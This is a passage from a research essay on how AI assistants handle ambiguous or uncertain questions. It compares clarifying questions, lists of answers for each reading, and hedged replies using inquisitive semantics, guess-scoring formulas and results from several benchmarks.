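| Ask if the request is ambiguous | 59.8% | 4.2 | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 24.6% |
| Detailed advice on when and what to ask | 64.7% | 2.1 | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 39.5% |

Simply telling the model to ask questions cut its wrong assumptions by two-thirds, but more than doubled the length of the conversations and led to many poor questions. The detailed advice worked better. Dutta's team developed it with an AI coding tool that reviewed 600 conversations from the same benchmarks, so it might help less outside them.

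OpenAI's published guidance has become more specific over time. *Introducing the Model Spec*, which announced a document on how OpenAI's models should behave, listed "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" among the default behaviors. The May 2024 version of that document let the assistant chat and ask questions when an "interactive" setting was on (OpenAI, 2024). When it was off, the assistant was to produce only the requested content, which makes sense if the output goes straight into another program that may have no way to reply. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists guidelines from a later version, which advises models to state their assumptions and to ask when appropriate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* suggests that developers tell the model to point out an ambiguity and then either ask up to three precise questions or present two or three plausible interpretations.

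### How benchmarks grade clarifying questions

*ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,020 ambiguous requests, each with a clarifying question. Language models wrote about 95% of them. The benchmark extends each request into six conversations, for a total of 6,120, each with a different simulated user: one who answers precisely, one who is vague, one who changes the subject, one who contradicts herself, one who gets facts wrong and one who refuses to clarify.

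At each turn, the model under test must begin its reply with either "The answer is" or "The clarifying question is". A reply that gives an answer for every reading therefore has no category of its own. Where the benchmark expects a question, such a reply presumably counts as a premature answer.

The main score is the share of turns on which the model makes the expected choice. It shows whether a reply raises an issue but not which one. On first turns, the request is always ambiguous and the model is expected to ask, which GPT-4.1 did 77.7% of the time. Su and Cardie found that it asked for clarification on only 0.3% of ambiguous questions. The requests differ, but much of the gap probably comes from instructions that present asking as one of two options.

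Luo's team concludes that models tend to ask too little, but some ask too much on the second turn. The expected choice was to answer if the user had refused to clarify or had given precise details. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered only 14.5% of the time after a refusal, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 36.8% of the time after precise details. Four of the six kinds of user call for another question on the second turn, so a model that always asked would score about 67%. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 77.1%.

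A separate score from 0 to 5 rates the quality of the questions. GPT-4.1 compares each question with a single reference question and gives full marks if they mean the same. The score does take into account which issue a question raises, but it rewards closeness to one particular issue. If the reference question is about a film's year and the assistant asks whether the film was animated, the assistant may lose marks even if both questions separate the readings equally well. GPT-4.1 also wrote about a quarter of the requests and reference questions and was one of the models tested, which may have helped its own results. The judge's scores correlated moderately with human ratings (0.66).

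*A Tri-Agent Framework for Evaluating and Aligning Question Clarification Capabilities* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2025) evaluates clarifying questions using three agents. One asks the questions, another plays the user and a third judges the conversation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet played all three roles in 200 conversations about supply chains. A user might ask "What is the forecast?" when she wants the sales forecast for a certain product at a certain warehouse next month. The judge knows the full request and compares it with the version the questioner arrives at.

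Two of the judge's measures concern which issue the questions raise. Completeness, which averaged 4.15 out of 5, measures whether the questioner tried to clarify every necessary detail and falls by a point for each omission. Relevance, which averaged 4.48, measures whether the questions addressed the actual ambiguity. The final request matched the user's intention in 87% of conversations. In some of the failures, the questioner stopped too soon. When it asked for a month and the user replied "the upcoming summer month", it accepted the reply, which did not settle the question in the theory's terms because June, July and August were all still possible.

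These scores need independent confirmation. The same model asked, answered and judged, and the only human check was one author's rating of completeness in 50 conversations. Those ratings correlated well with the judge's (0.87).

The table sorts the measures in the four benchmarks by what they record about a question.

| Benchmark | Whether the reply raises an issue | Which issue it raises | Other things |
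|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | choice between answering and asking | similarity to a reference question | none |
| Zhao and colleagues | detection of ambiguity | completeness, relevance | clarity, turns, handling of unsupported requests, final request |
| Dutta and colleagues | none | repeated and irrelevant questions | wrong assumptions, accuracy, turns |
| Ta and colleagues | none | unsupported and redundant questions | finding the intended reading, length |

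None of these benchmarks lists a question's alternatives and works out which answer each one leads to. Matching questions to variables comes closest, but it can fail to catch a question that is too coarse. For example, a program that matched "Was it a film from before 2000 or after?" to the variable "year" might have the simulated user supply the exact year, which a real user might not do.

Even so, scoring questions separately from success reveals differences between models. Ta and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout both found the intended reading about 79% of the time, but GPT-4.1 averaged 1.2 turns of questions and Llama 4 Scout averaged 2.1. After deductions for length and poor questions, GPT-4.1 scored 0.66 and Llama 4 Scout scored 0.44.

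### Answering every reading in one turn

Saparina and Lapata trained a model to list up to five readings, each with its answer, instead of asking a clarifying question. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries replies and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Scoring a reply requires only a set of reference answers, so nobody has to write the readings or clarifying questions.

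Write G for the set of reference answers and L for the list of answers the model gives. The scoring has three steps:

1. Compare every answer in L with every answer in G and give each pair a similarity between 0 and 1. For database queries, the similarity is 1 if they return the same results and 0 otherwise. For answers in ordinary language, it depends on how many words they share.
2. Match answers in L with answers in G so that each is used at most once and the total similarity, T, is as high as possible.
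3. If the request is ambiguous, the reward is recall, T/|G|, where |G| is the number of reference answers. If it is unambiguous, the reward is precision, T/|L|, where |L| is the number of answers listed.

Recall encourages the model to cover every reading, while precision discourages it from inventing readings for a clear request. For the request about the snake, G contains "Sterling Holloway" and "Scarlett Johansson". Four possible replies would earn these rewards, leaving aside the wording of the readings:

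| Answers in the list | Total similarity T | Reward T/2 |
|---|---|---|
| "Sterling Holloway" | 1 | 0.5 |
| "Sterling Holloway" and "Scarlett Johansson" | 2 | 1 |
| both of these and "Cate Blanchett" | 2 | 1 |
| one answer: "Sterling Holloway or Scarlett Johansson" | 0.57 | 0.29 |

Two of the five words in the "or" answer match "Sterling Holloway", which gives a word-level precision of 2/5, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 2 × 0.4 × 1 / 1.4 = 0.57. The F1 score against "Scarlett Johansson" is the same, but the answer can be matched to only one name, so the reward is half of 0.57. Adding Cate Blanchett doesn't lower the reward because the request is ambiguous. If the user had named the 2016 film, listing Holloway as well as Johansson would have halved the reward.

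The reward doesn't depend on which reading goes with which answer, so a model that swapped the two actors would get the full reward and would also pass CircleClar's check. Saparina and Lapata had people check 172 pairs from ambiguous requests, and in about 91% of judgments the raters said the reading fitted its answer. But the raters were told to judge the fit even if the answer was wrong, so the check doesn't show how many of the pairs were true.

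The two main datasets used to test the method were Abg-CoQA and Ambrosia. Abg-CoQA contains questions about a passage, asked during a conversation. Ambrosia contains requests for information from a database, such as "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", where the budget may apply to both genres or only to thrillers. The table gives results for ambiguous requests. Recall is the share of reference answers the model found, precision is the share of its answers that were right, and full coverage is the share of requests for which it found every reference answer.

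| Model | Abg-CoQA: recall / precision / full coverage | Ambrosia: recall / precision / full coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, prompted to list readings | 62.3 / 42.7 / 45.5 | 22.5 / 30.8 / 3.8 |
| Qwen3 4B, trained to list readings and answers | 78.1 / 53.5 / 61.0 | 82.4 / 77.5 / 74.1 |
| Qwen3 4B, trained to list answers only | 78.9 / 45.5 / 61.8 | 82.4 / 78.3 / 71.8 |
| GPT-5.4 at high effort, prompted to list readings | not tested | 50.3 / 45.7 / 16.0 |

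The small trained model found every answer far more often than GPT-5.4 did, though it had been trained on Ambrosia and GPT-5.4 had not. On another database benchmark, outside its training data, its full coverage was 49.1%. Saparina and Lapata trained the model on three ambiguous requests for every unambiguous one, and without this adjustment its full coverage on Ambrosia fell to 9.2%.

The trained model's main weakness is that it lists too many answers. Its precision on the unambiguous questions in Abg-CoQA was only 40.7%, so many users with a clear question would get answers to questions they hadn't asked.

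Leaving out the readings hardly changed recall or coverage, but it would matter a great deal to a user, because a list of names alone helps her no more than the "or" answer does. Lists with and without readings contain different information, but a grader that checks only the names would score them the same.

### A turn or a list

Asking a clarifying question requires an extra turn from the user, while answering every reading gives her more to read. Suppose there are k readings, reading one answer takes her effort a, and an extra turn takes effort t. A question that offers the readings as options has to name them all, just as a list of answers does, so the effort of reading those names doesn't affect the comparison. The list then requires ka and the question requires a + t, so by this rough calculation the list takes less effort if (k − 1)a < t.

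If a turn takes as much effort as reading four short answers, the list takes less effort for up to four readings and the same effort for five. The length of the answers matters as much as the number of readings. Two actors' names take a moment to read, but two travel itineraries may take longer than replying to a question. The calculation somewhat overstates the effort of reading a list, because a user who spots her own reading can skip the rest.

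When a question has too many readings, neither listing them in a clarifying question nor answering each one works well. Saparina and Lapata report that about 7% of AmbigQA questions have more than five readings and that one has 41. A clarifying question with 41 options would be almost as tedious as a list of 41 answers. The assistant could instead ask an open question, such as "Which year do you mean?", or start with a broad question that narrows the readings. Yes-or-no questions that halved the remaining readings each time would take up to six turns to get from 41 to one.

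The model's knowledge also affects the choice, because a list requires an answer to every reading, while a clarifying question requires an answer only to the reading the user chooses. When Su and Cardie gave GPT-4.1 the fuller rewrites without retrieved passages, it answered 55.0% of them correctly, but it got every rewrite right for only 21.4% of the original ambiguous questions. A list from such a model would usually contain at least one false answer. The answer to the user's own reading might be just as reliable either way, but a grader that checks the whole reply would find more errors in the list.

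Direct comparisons between the two forms are less informative than they look. Saparina and Lapata also had their trained model ask open questions, used a larger model to simulate every reply a user might give, and collected the resulting answers. Full coverage on Ambrosia was 63.4% with questions and 74.1% with lists. But they had trained the model only to list answers, and some of the errors came from the simulated user. Full coverage also requires correct answers for every possible user, whereas a real user needs only her own answer to be correct.

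Dutta and colleagues leave lists of answers out of their comparison. They argue that a reply with several answers is several attempts, and that each answer can be read as an assumption about what the user meant. This is a reasonable way to measure the effort of producing the answers, but it misdescribes what the reply asserts, because an answer tied to its own reading doesn't assume the user meant that reading.

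Saparina and Lapata favor a mixture in which the assistant offers the readings as options and lets the user type something else if none fits. They did not test which form people prefer, but they suggest it may depend on the task, with lists suiting technical work and questions suiting conversation.

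## Hedged answers

Clarifying questions and lists of answers work best when the assistant knows the facts and is unsure only of what the user meant. An assistant that is also unsure of the facts can refuse, guess or hedge. Three common hedges are "It was Holloway or Johansson", "It might have been Holloway" and "It was probably Holloway". Each weakens the claim in a different way, so a grader that labels all three "hedged" loses information.

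Suppose the user has asked about the 1967 film, so there is no doubt about which film she means. We then need only the three worlds used earlier: Holloway voiced the snake in w1, Johansson did in w2, and somebody else did in w3.

### "It was Holloway or Johansson"

This reply rules out w3. In Groenendijk and Roelofsen's 2009 version of the theory, it also raises the question of which actor it was, because it has two alternatives, {w1} and {w2}. In the later book, it has only one alternative, {w1, w2}, so it raises no question.

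Ciardelli, Groenendijk and Roelofsen (2014), in *Information, Issues, and Attention*, suggest a way to reach the later result while keeping the earlier treatment of "or". They hypothesize that the form of a statement itself contributes to meaning by removing the issue. The word "or" supplies two possibilities wherever it occurs. In "Was it Holloway or Johansson?", said with falling pitch, the choice between them stays open for the hearer. In "It was Holloway or Johansson", the statement form removes the request to choose.

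A grader can reasonably treat "It was Holloway or Johansson" with a full stop as raising no issue, and "Holloway or Johansson?" as raising one. A hearer can reply "OK" to the statement but not to the question, which supports this distinction. Ciardelli's team offer the idea only as a hypothesis, but it fits written replies well.

The earlier operator ! replaced a sentence's alternatives with their union. The proposed operation adds the union and keeps the alternatives. Suppose the user asked whether it was Holloway, Johansson or somebody else. The reply "It was Holloway or Johansson" has three possibilities: {w1}, {w2} and {w1, w2}. "It wasn't somebody else" conveys the same information and also raises no issue, but its only possibility is {w1, w2}, so it doesn't put each actor forward separately.

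Keeping the possibilities separate also helps explain why the user concludes that the assistant doesn't know which actor it was. She can see two shorter statements it might have made, "It was Holloway" and "It was Johansson". Either would have told her more, so she assumes it lacked the information to make either. A theory that treats a statement's meaning as a single set of worlds can't easily explain why she compares the reply with those two statements in particular.

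The reply's issue content has two alternatives under the 2009 treatment of "or" and none under the later one, but the user knows exactly as much either way. The question a reply raises is therefore distinct from what it leaves unanswered. To measure what is left unanswered, a grader has to compare the reply's information with the user's original question.

### "It might have been Holloway"

Ciardelli and colleagues wrote the 2014 paper mainly to explain "might". They propose that "John might be in London" draws attention to the possibility that he is there, and they call this kind of meaning attentive content. The sentence doesn't inform anyone that John is in London, and unlike "Is John in London?" it doesn't call for an informative response.

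The version of the theory they started from discarded any possibility that lay inside a larger one, because the smaller possibility made no difference to the information or the issue. To capture attention, they stop discarding it. "It might have been Holloway" then has two possibilities:

{{w1}, {w1, w2, w3}}

The sentence has two possibilities, {w1} and the trivial possibility, which is the set of all worlds. Their union is also the set of all worlds, so the sentence rules nothing out. Because that union is itself one of the possibilities, the sentence raises no issue and only draws attention to {w1}.

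The basic theory cannot record this. Its propositions contain every subset of each of their members, so any proposition that contains {w1, w2, w3} already contains {w1}. "It might have been Holloway" therefore gets the same proposition as "Somebody voiced the snake". As a result, a score with only two parts, information and issue, cannot distinguish the hedge from an empty reply.

A third part would record the possibilities that lie inside larger ones, which Ciardelli and colleagues call residual attentive content. They show that the three parts together determine a sentence's meaning in the extended theory. The table applies their definitions to four replies.

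| Reply | Worlds it rules out | Issue it raises | Possibilities it draws attention to |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Somebody voiced the snake." | none | none | none |
| "It might have been Holloway." | none | none | {w1} |
| "It might have been Holloway or Johansson." | none | none | {w1} and {w2} |
| "It was Holloway or Johansson." | w3 | none | {w1} and {w2} |

No published grading scheme appears to use this third part, but it would support two simple checks. The first is whether the correct answer is among the possibilities the reply mentions. If the user had asked about the 2016 film, "It might have been Johansson" would pass and "It might have been Holloway" would fail, although neither asserts anything. The second is whether the assistant's own information is consistent with every possibility the reply mentions.

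The second check comes from the paper's rules of conversation, in which Ciardelli's team require each possibility in a sentence to be compatible with the speaker's information. They call this inquisitive sincerity, though an earlier rule of the same name instead forbids raising an issue one can settle. An assistant that knows Johansson voiced the snake in the 2016 film is therefore insincere if it says "It might have been Holloway." A hearer who knows that a possibility is false should say so, to prevent others from continuing to take it seriously.

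The usual alternative is to treat "might" as a report that something is compatible with the speaker's information. The two accounts give different results for "John might be in London or in Paris". If the sentence only reports that "London or Paris" is compatible with what the speaker knows, she could say it while certain that John is not in London. Most hearers would feel misled. On the attentive account, this is because the sentence raises London as a separate possibility. On the same account, an assistant that has ruled out Holloway is wrong to say "It might have been Holloway or Johansson".

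Negation provides more evidence. "It is not consistent with my beliefs that John is in London" is a normal sentence, but "John might not be in London" cannot mean this and can only draw attention to the possibility that he is elsewhere. In the theory, negating a sentence leaves only the worlds outside the union of its possibilities. For a "might" sentence, that union contains every world, so negating the whole sentence would give a contradiction. Hearers therefore apply the "not" to "John is in London" instead.

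The account fits less well when "might" appears inside some longer sentences, where it does seem to mean that something is compatible with somebody's information. Ciardelli and colleagues could call the word ambiguous, but they would then lose their explanation of negation. They suggest instead that the meaning of "might" is sometimes strengthened before it combines with the rest of the sentence. This extra step complicates the account, but it doesn't affect simple replies such as "It might have been Holloway".

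A user who hears "might" usually also concludes that the assistant doesn't know the answer, since a direct statement would have been more informative. This inference depends on the situation. In the paper's example, a mother helping with homework says Napoleon "might have been a French emperor". She knows he was, but wants her child to check.

A hedge can also cover only part of a reply. An assistant that is sure of the 2016 cast but not the 1967 one could say, "In the 2016 film it was Johansson, and in the 1967 film it might have been Holloway." In the extended theory, this reply asserts the first half and draws attention to the possibility that the second half is also true. Labeling the whole reply "hedged" would hide that the assistant gave the first answer without reservation.

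### "It was probably Holloway"

A set of worlds records which possibilities are open but not how likely they are. When the candidates are Holloway and Johansson, one assistant may be 90% sure it was Holloway and another only 10% sure. Both are in the state {w1, w2}, but only the first can sincerely say "It was probably Holloway".

Attentive content doesn't solve this. "Probably Holloway" rules out no world and raises no issue, and if we say that it draws attention to Holloway, it gets the same three parts as "might". But the two words aren't equivalent, because "It might have been Holloway, and it might have been Johansson" makes sense, while "It was probably Holloway, and it was probably Johansson" contradicts itself.

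Another idea is to let "probably" rule out the less likely worlds. An example from Dorst and Mandelkern (2021), in *Good Guesses*, shows what goes wrong. Four law schools have accepted a student called Latif. Judging by where earlier applicants with the same choice went, his chances of going to each are:

| Yale | Harvard | Stanford | NYU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | 30% | 20% | 12% |

Suppose a student is certain to go to Yale, Harvard, Stanford or NYU. For each school, it is reasonable to say that he probably won't go there, since the chance that he will go elsewhere is 62% for Yale, 70% for Harvard, 80% for Stanford and 88% for NYU. If each of these four statements ruled out its school, no school would be left.

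The natural repair is to attach probabilities to the worlds in a state and to let a state support "probably A" when A has more than half of the probability. Grading then has to change too. If it turns out that Johansson voiced the snake, "It was probably Holloway" was unlucky or poorly judged, but one case can't show which. A grader would need many replies with "probably" to see how often the named answer was right. (In practice, models' hedges barely separate their right answers from their wrong ones.)

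### Accuracy against informativity

Probabilities also help to assess "or" answers. People asked to guess where Latif will go might naturally say "Yale" or "Yale or Harvard". "Yale, Stanford, or NYU" is a strange guess, even though it is more likely to be true than "Yale or Harvard" (70% against 68%). "Not Yale" is also strange, though it is far more likely to be true than "Yale" (62% against 38%).

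Dorst and Mandelkern explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and informativity. A guesser wants to be right but also wants to narrow down the answers. For a question Q and a guess p, their formula for the expected value of the guess is:

E_Q^J(p) = P(p) · J^(Q_p)

P(p) is the probability that the guess is true. Q_p is its informativity, the proportion of complete answers that it rules out. "Yale" rules out three of the four schools, so its Q_p is 3/4. "Yale or Harvard" rules out two, so its Q_p is 1/2. J, which is at least 1, measures how much the guesser values informativity. A true guess is worth J^(Q_p), and a false one is worth nothing. The table gives the values for J = 5.

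| Guess | Probability | Share ruled out | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yale | 38% | 3/4 | 1.27 |
| Yale or Harvard | 68% | 1/2 | 1.52 |
| Yale, Harvard, or Stanford | 88% | 1/4 | 1.32 |
| One of the four | 100% | 0 | 1.00 |
| Yale, Stanford, or NYU | 70% | 1/4 | 1.05 |
| Not Yale | 62% | 1/4 | 0.93 |

The best guess depends on J. "One of the four" is best when J is below 1.67, "Yale, Harvard, or Stanford" from 1.67 to 2.80, "Yale or Harvard" from 2.80 to 10.25, and "Yale" above that. "Yale, Stanford, or NYU" is not the best guess at any J, because "Yale, Harvard, or Stanford" rules out just as many schools and is more likely to be true. In general, a good guess never includes an answer while leaving out a more likely one. Dorst and Mandelkern call this condition Filtering.

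A grader can't assess a hedge from the probabilities alone, but also needs to know which question it answers. A sensible guesser can say "Yale" when asked where Latif will go, yet say "no" when asked "Will Latif go to Yale?", because the second question has only two complete answers and "no" is more likely.

The formula can be turned into a mark for assistants, though Dorst and Mandelkern did not design it for that. Suppose a user asks who played Annie in the 2014 film. The assistant has muddled its casts and thinks there is a 50% chance that it was Quvenzhané Wallis, 35% that it was Aileen Quinn and 15% that it was Alicia Morton. These are the expected marks for four replies:

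| Reply | Chance of being true | J = 1 | J = 3 | J = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wallis" | 50% | 0.50 | 1.04 | 2.00 |
| "Wallis or Quinn" | 85% | 0.85 | 1.23 | 1.70 |
| "Wallis or Morton" | 65% | 0.65 | 0.94 | 1.30 |
| "Wallis, Quinn or Morton" | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For "Wallis or Quinn" at J = 3, the calculation is 0.85 × 3^(1/3) = 1.23. This hedge is the best reply for any J between about 1.63 and 4.91.

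The grader has the correct answer, Wallis, so it can directly award the value of a true or false reply. At J = 3, "Wallis" scores 2.08, "Wallis or Quinn" scores 1.44, the full list scores 1 and "Quinn" scores 0. The formula specifies the score for an "or" answer, which Kalai's proposal to announce a penalty for wrong answers left open. It also gives the assistant a reason to hedge when it is unsure. At J = 3, the assistant should drop Quinn only if Wallis has more than 69% of the two names' combined probability, and here she has 59%.

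The formula works better for doubts about facts than for doubts about what the user meant. If she asks about the snake without naming a film, an assistant that knows both casts can give an answer for each film, and this reply is certain to be true. But the reply rules out neither Holloway nor Johansson as the answer to her question, so its informativity is zero. The formula gives it the same value as "Holloway or Johansson", although only the film-by-film reply tells her what she wants to know. "Might" and "probably" cause a similar problem, because they don't rule anything out either.

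### Two criticisms of the formula

Skipper, in *Good Guesses as Accuracy-Specificity Tradeoffs*, accepts the trade-off but objects to how Dorst and Mandelkern measure informativity, which he calls specificity. One objection concerns guesses made without evidence. On their measure, with J = 4, someone guessing a coin toss should be indifferent between "heads" and "heads or tails", but someone guessing a die roll should not be indifferent between "one" and "some number from one to six". The expected value is 0.53 for "one" and 1 for "some number from one to six", and the guess with the highest expected value names four of the six numbers.

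Skipper finds this odd. He compares guesses to bets at fair odds, where a bet on one face of the die pays six dollars, a bet on two faces pays three, and so on. All of these bets are worth a dollar on average, so a person who neither likes nor dislikes risk has no reason to prefer one over another. He argues that some value of J should make guesses neutral in the same way, whatever the number of answers.

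His other objection is that irrelevant alternatives can change which guess is better. In a golf tournament, Tiger Woods has a 98% chance of winning, Phil Mickelson has 1% and the remaining players share 1%. "Woods" seems a better guess than "Woods or Mickelson", and at J = 5 the formula scores it higher if we count the other players as a single answer. If we list them separately, "Woods or Mickelson" scores higher once there are 159 players in all, although neither man's chances have changed.

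This objection is serious for grading, because most factual questions don't come with a fixed list of answers. Suppose a grader allows for a thousand actors who could have played Annie and sets J at 3. A reply that names only the right actor earns 2.997, and one that names her and one other earns 2.993. Even a list of a hundred names earns 2.69 if it includes the right one. An assistant could therefore list many guesses and lose little of its score. Haas and colleagues rewrote their grading rule to prevent this.

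Skipper's remedy is to replace Q_p with log(|Q|/c), where |Q| is the number of complete answers and c is the number that the guess leaves open. Adding a second name then reduces the value of a true guess by the same factor regardless of the number of candidates. When J equals e (about 2.72), the neutral point for natural logarithms, a true reply with two names is worth half as much as one with a single name, and a true reply with a hundred names is worth a hundredth as much. This is clearly the better measure for open-ended questions.

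Dorst and Mandelkern hold that a guesser should be free to include any number of answers, and their formula always allows this for some J. Under Skipper's formula, if three horses have chances of 50%, 26% and 24%, no J makes the two most likely horses the best guess, so the guesser should name either the favorite or all three. Skipper replies that it is odd to include the second horse and leave out a third that is almost as likely to win. The restriction seems a minor drawback for a grader, since a user gains little from a hedge that includes one of two nearly equal candidates and leaves out the other.

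Linnemann and Azhar (2024), in *Better permissible guesses*, don't use J. They call a guess permissible if no other guess is better on accuracy or specificity while doing at least as well on the other. Economists call the set of such options a Pareto front. In the Annie example, "Wallis", "Wallis or Quinn" and the full list are all permissible. "Wallis or Morton" is not, because "Wallis or Quinn" is just as specific and more likely to be true. Their account still lets a guess include any number of answers, and it works with any measure of specificity that rises as a guess leaves fewer answers open.

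This lets a grader fault a badly chosen hedge without deciding how much specificity is worth. But it doesn't rank the permissible guesses, so an assistant that always listed every candidate would never be at fault. To reward specific answers, a grader still needs a weight such as J, as well as the assistant's probabilities, which it might estimate by asking the same question many times.

Linnemann and Azhar add that a permissible guess can still be a poor one, because the guesser may be able to improve her probabilities. Someone who has no idea how many penguins would fit in her kitchen can estimate how many fit in a shoebox, how many shoeboxes fit in a moving box, and how many moving boxes fit in the kitchen, then multiply the three. An assistant with a search tool can do even better by looking up the cast.

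### How recent evaluations label hedges

The rubric in *Jagged Judges*, published in August 2026, counts any caveat or opposing view as a hedge, so it captures little of these distinctions. It comes from an earlier benchmark of political prompts, and a judge uses it to rate hedging from 1 to 5. A reply rated 1 argues directly for one view. A reply rated 3 has several caveats or briefly mentions other perspectives, but its position is still clear. A reply rated 5 is so heavily qualified that it is hard to find a position in it.

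Some prompts ask the assistant to "evaluate the evidence for and against" a political position. A reply that presents both sides may fully answer the user's question and still get a high hedging score, because the rubric measures how one-sided a reply is as much as how far the assistant commits itself.

The researchers, at Meta, had nine models apply the rubric and then challenged their verdicts. When the researchers just repeated the task, the models changed 0.1% of their yes-or-no labels for hedging. When the researchers told them, over as many as ten turns, that three independent reviewers disagreed, the models changed 54.0% of these labels. On the five-point scale, 31.6% of ratings moved by two or more points. Across all types of challenge, an average of 87.5% of the changes to yes-or-no labels were towards "hedged", but only 27.8% of the changes on the five-point scale were towards more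 hedging. In every other judging task, the yes-or-no scale also had a larger share of changes towards the stricter verdict than the five-point scale did, so the difference may come from the scales rather than from hedging itself.

Most judges work alone and never face an argument, so the high repeatability matters more in practice than the changes under pressure. But a judge can apply a label consistently even when the category mixes different things. The hedging task also had no reference labels, so the results don't show whether the first or the revised verdicts were better.

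Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *MARO*, used narrower categories. MARO is a system of five language-model agents that answers questions from 245 Korean policy reports. The team compared it with a simpler system that retrieves passages and writes an answer in one step. They used 100 questions, of which the reports could not answer ten. A keyword rule sorted the replies into three groups:

- A clean refusal says in under 400 characters that the answer "cannot be confirmed".
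- A hedge uses the same phrase in a longer reply, or uses another phrase that admits a gap, such as one meaning "not specified".
- An answer contains none of these phrases.

Each system answered the full set of questions three times. The table adds up the three runs.

| System | Type of question | Clean refusals | Hedges | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARO | unanswerable (30 replies) | 0 | 24 | 6 |
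| MARO | answerable (270 replies) | 0 | 2 | 268 |
| Simpler system | unanswerable (30 replies) | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Simpler system | answerable (270 replies) | 55 | 0 | 215 |

MARO never simply declined to answer. On unanswerable questions, it usually said that the evidence was missing and then gave related information. When asked for Cheongju's 2024 budget for an on-demand bus service, it said that the material did not give the figure, then reported the city's subsidies for ordinary city and rural buses in 2019 and 2020. The simpler system refused all ten unanswerable questions, but it also refused about a fifth of the answerable ones. In about half of those cases, it had retrieved at least one of the passages it needed.

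The reply about the buses leaves the user's question entirely open and answers a different one. It makes no claim about the 2024 budget, so it isn't a hedge like "or", "might" or "probably", which weaken a claim. Khoeurn and colleagues warn that a figure from another year can mislead a reader as much as a confident wrong answer. Their rule would miss the hedges discussed above. Neither "It was Holloway or Johansson" nor "It might have been Holloway" mentions a gap in the evidence, so an English version of the rule would presumably code both as answers.

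On the answerable questions, MARO scored 0.141 points higher than the simpler system for correctness, on a scale from 0 to 2. Its lead fell to 0.060 over all 100 questions because the simpler system could earn full marks for refusing the unanswerable ones, and a lead that small could not be distinguished from chance. The team also tested a check that could replace a poorly supported answer with a refusal. Depending on the version and the run, MARO then refused five to eight of the ten unanswerable questions, but also six to eleven of the ninety answerable ones.

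These results should be read with caution because there were only ten unanswerable questions and the main experiments used Qwen3-14B, a small model by current standards. Human reviewers agreed with the keyword rule about clean refusals in 67 of 80 ratings, but with a language-model judge in only 45. Nobody checked the distinction between hedges and answers, where "or", "might" and "probably" would cause the most trouble.

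## Should the two contents be scored separately?

A grader with one label for "It was Holloway or Johansson" has to decide whether a true but unhelpful reply is good or bad. With two entries, it could record what the reply asserts and, separately, what the reply leaves open. The argument for two entries is original, though published work supports parts of it. It has four premises:

1. Two replies can assert the same thing and leave different questions open.
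2. The difference matters to users.
3. A single label hides the difference.
4. Graders can label the two contents reliably.

### Replies that assert the same thing

Neither "Do you mean the 1967 film or the 2016 one?" nor "Would you like just the name or a full sentence?" asserts anything, but only the first helps an assistant find the actor. The first premise therefore holds for any two clarifying questions that ask for different information. Ciardelli and colleagues describe an utterance as a proposal to update what the speakers have established. A speaker who makes a statement proposes one update, while a speaker who asks a question proposes two or more and lets the hearer choose, so these two questions differ in the updates they offer.

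Hedges are harder to score. In the later version of the theory, "It was Holloway or Johansson" raises no issue, and neither does "It was Holloway." If a grader recorded only the issues that replies raise, the second entry would be blank for both. The grader should instead use that entry to record what a reply leaves open in the user's request, whether or not the reply asks about it.

A reply can also ask several questions at once, such as "Which film do you mean, and would you like a full sentence?" The theory can merge these into a single issue, which a state settles if it settles both. Ciardelli and colleagues note that some purposes require keeping the issues apart. Grading is one of them, because a grader who merged these two questions couldn't mark the first as useful and the second as useless.

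### Whether the difference matters to users

Asking about the film gets the user her answer in the next turn, while asking about full sentences wastes that turn. So the difference between the questions can matter, but there is little evidence about how real people react.

*CLAIM* (2026) presents a method that uses measures of a model's uncertainty to improve how it asks for clarification. Three experts and a group of ordinary users compared its replies with those of other models, without knowing which model wrote which reply. Each group judged 100 sampled cases for each of the other models. CLAIM won more comparisons than it lost against most of them, though ties were more common against the stronger ones. People evidently notice differences between replies to unclear requests, but they judged each reply as a whole, so they may have been responding to its tone or length as much as to what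 it asked.

A score that recorded the exact alternatives a reply leaves open would also register distinctions that hardly matter, such as the one between the cinema and the DVD. It is more useful to record who can settle each open question and whether settling it would help.

### Clarifying questions marked as errors

Sadi and colleagues showed how much can depend on the label a clarifying question gets. They took 142 factual questions, 78 on general knowledge and 64 on specialist subjects, and wrote a second version of each that left out the person or thing it was about. "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The answer key stayed the same. Five open-weight models received both versions with an instruction to answer accurately and concisely, which produced 710 replies to each set of questions.

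The models answered 98.3% of the full questions. When the referent was missing, they asked for clarification or declined 33.7% of the time and answered the rest. The error rate among attempted answers rose from 39.1% to 52.0%.

| Model | Asked or declined, referent missing | Error rate, full question | Error rate, referent missing | Wrong answers without a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 33.1% | 41.7% | 60.0% | 80.9% |
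| Gemma 4 31B | 32.4% | 38.6% | 50.0% | 60.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 31.7% | 40.0% | 55.7% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 35.9% | 34.5% | 50.5% | 71.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 35.2% | 40.7% | 43.5% | 82.5% |
| All five | 33.7% | 39.1% | 52.0% | 75.3% |

The models may also have answered the harder questions less often, which would distort a simple comparison of error rates. But the result holds in the 469 cases where a model answered both versions of a question. The model got only the full version right in 97 of these cases and only the incomplete version right in 20.

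These models asked for clarification much more often than those in Su and Cardie's tests, none of which did so for more than 4.9% of ambiguous questions. One likely reason is that "this chief" obviously refers to somebody the user hasn't named, whereas nothing in the request about the snake shows that there are two films. An "error" also means only a mismatch with the answer key, so a model that took "this chief" to be Sitting Bull and replied "Sioux" would have been right about him but still counted as making an error.

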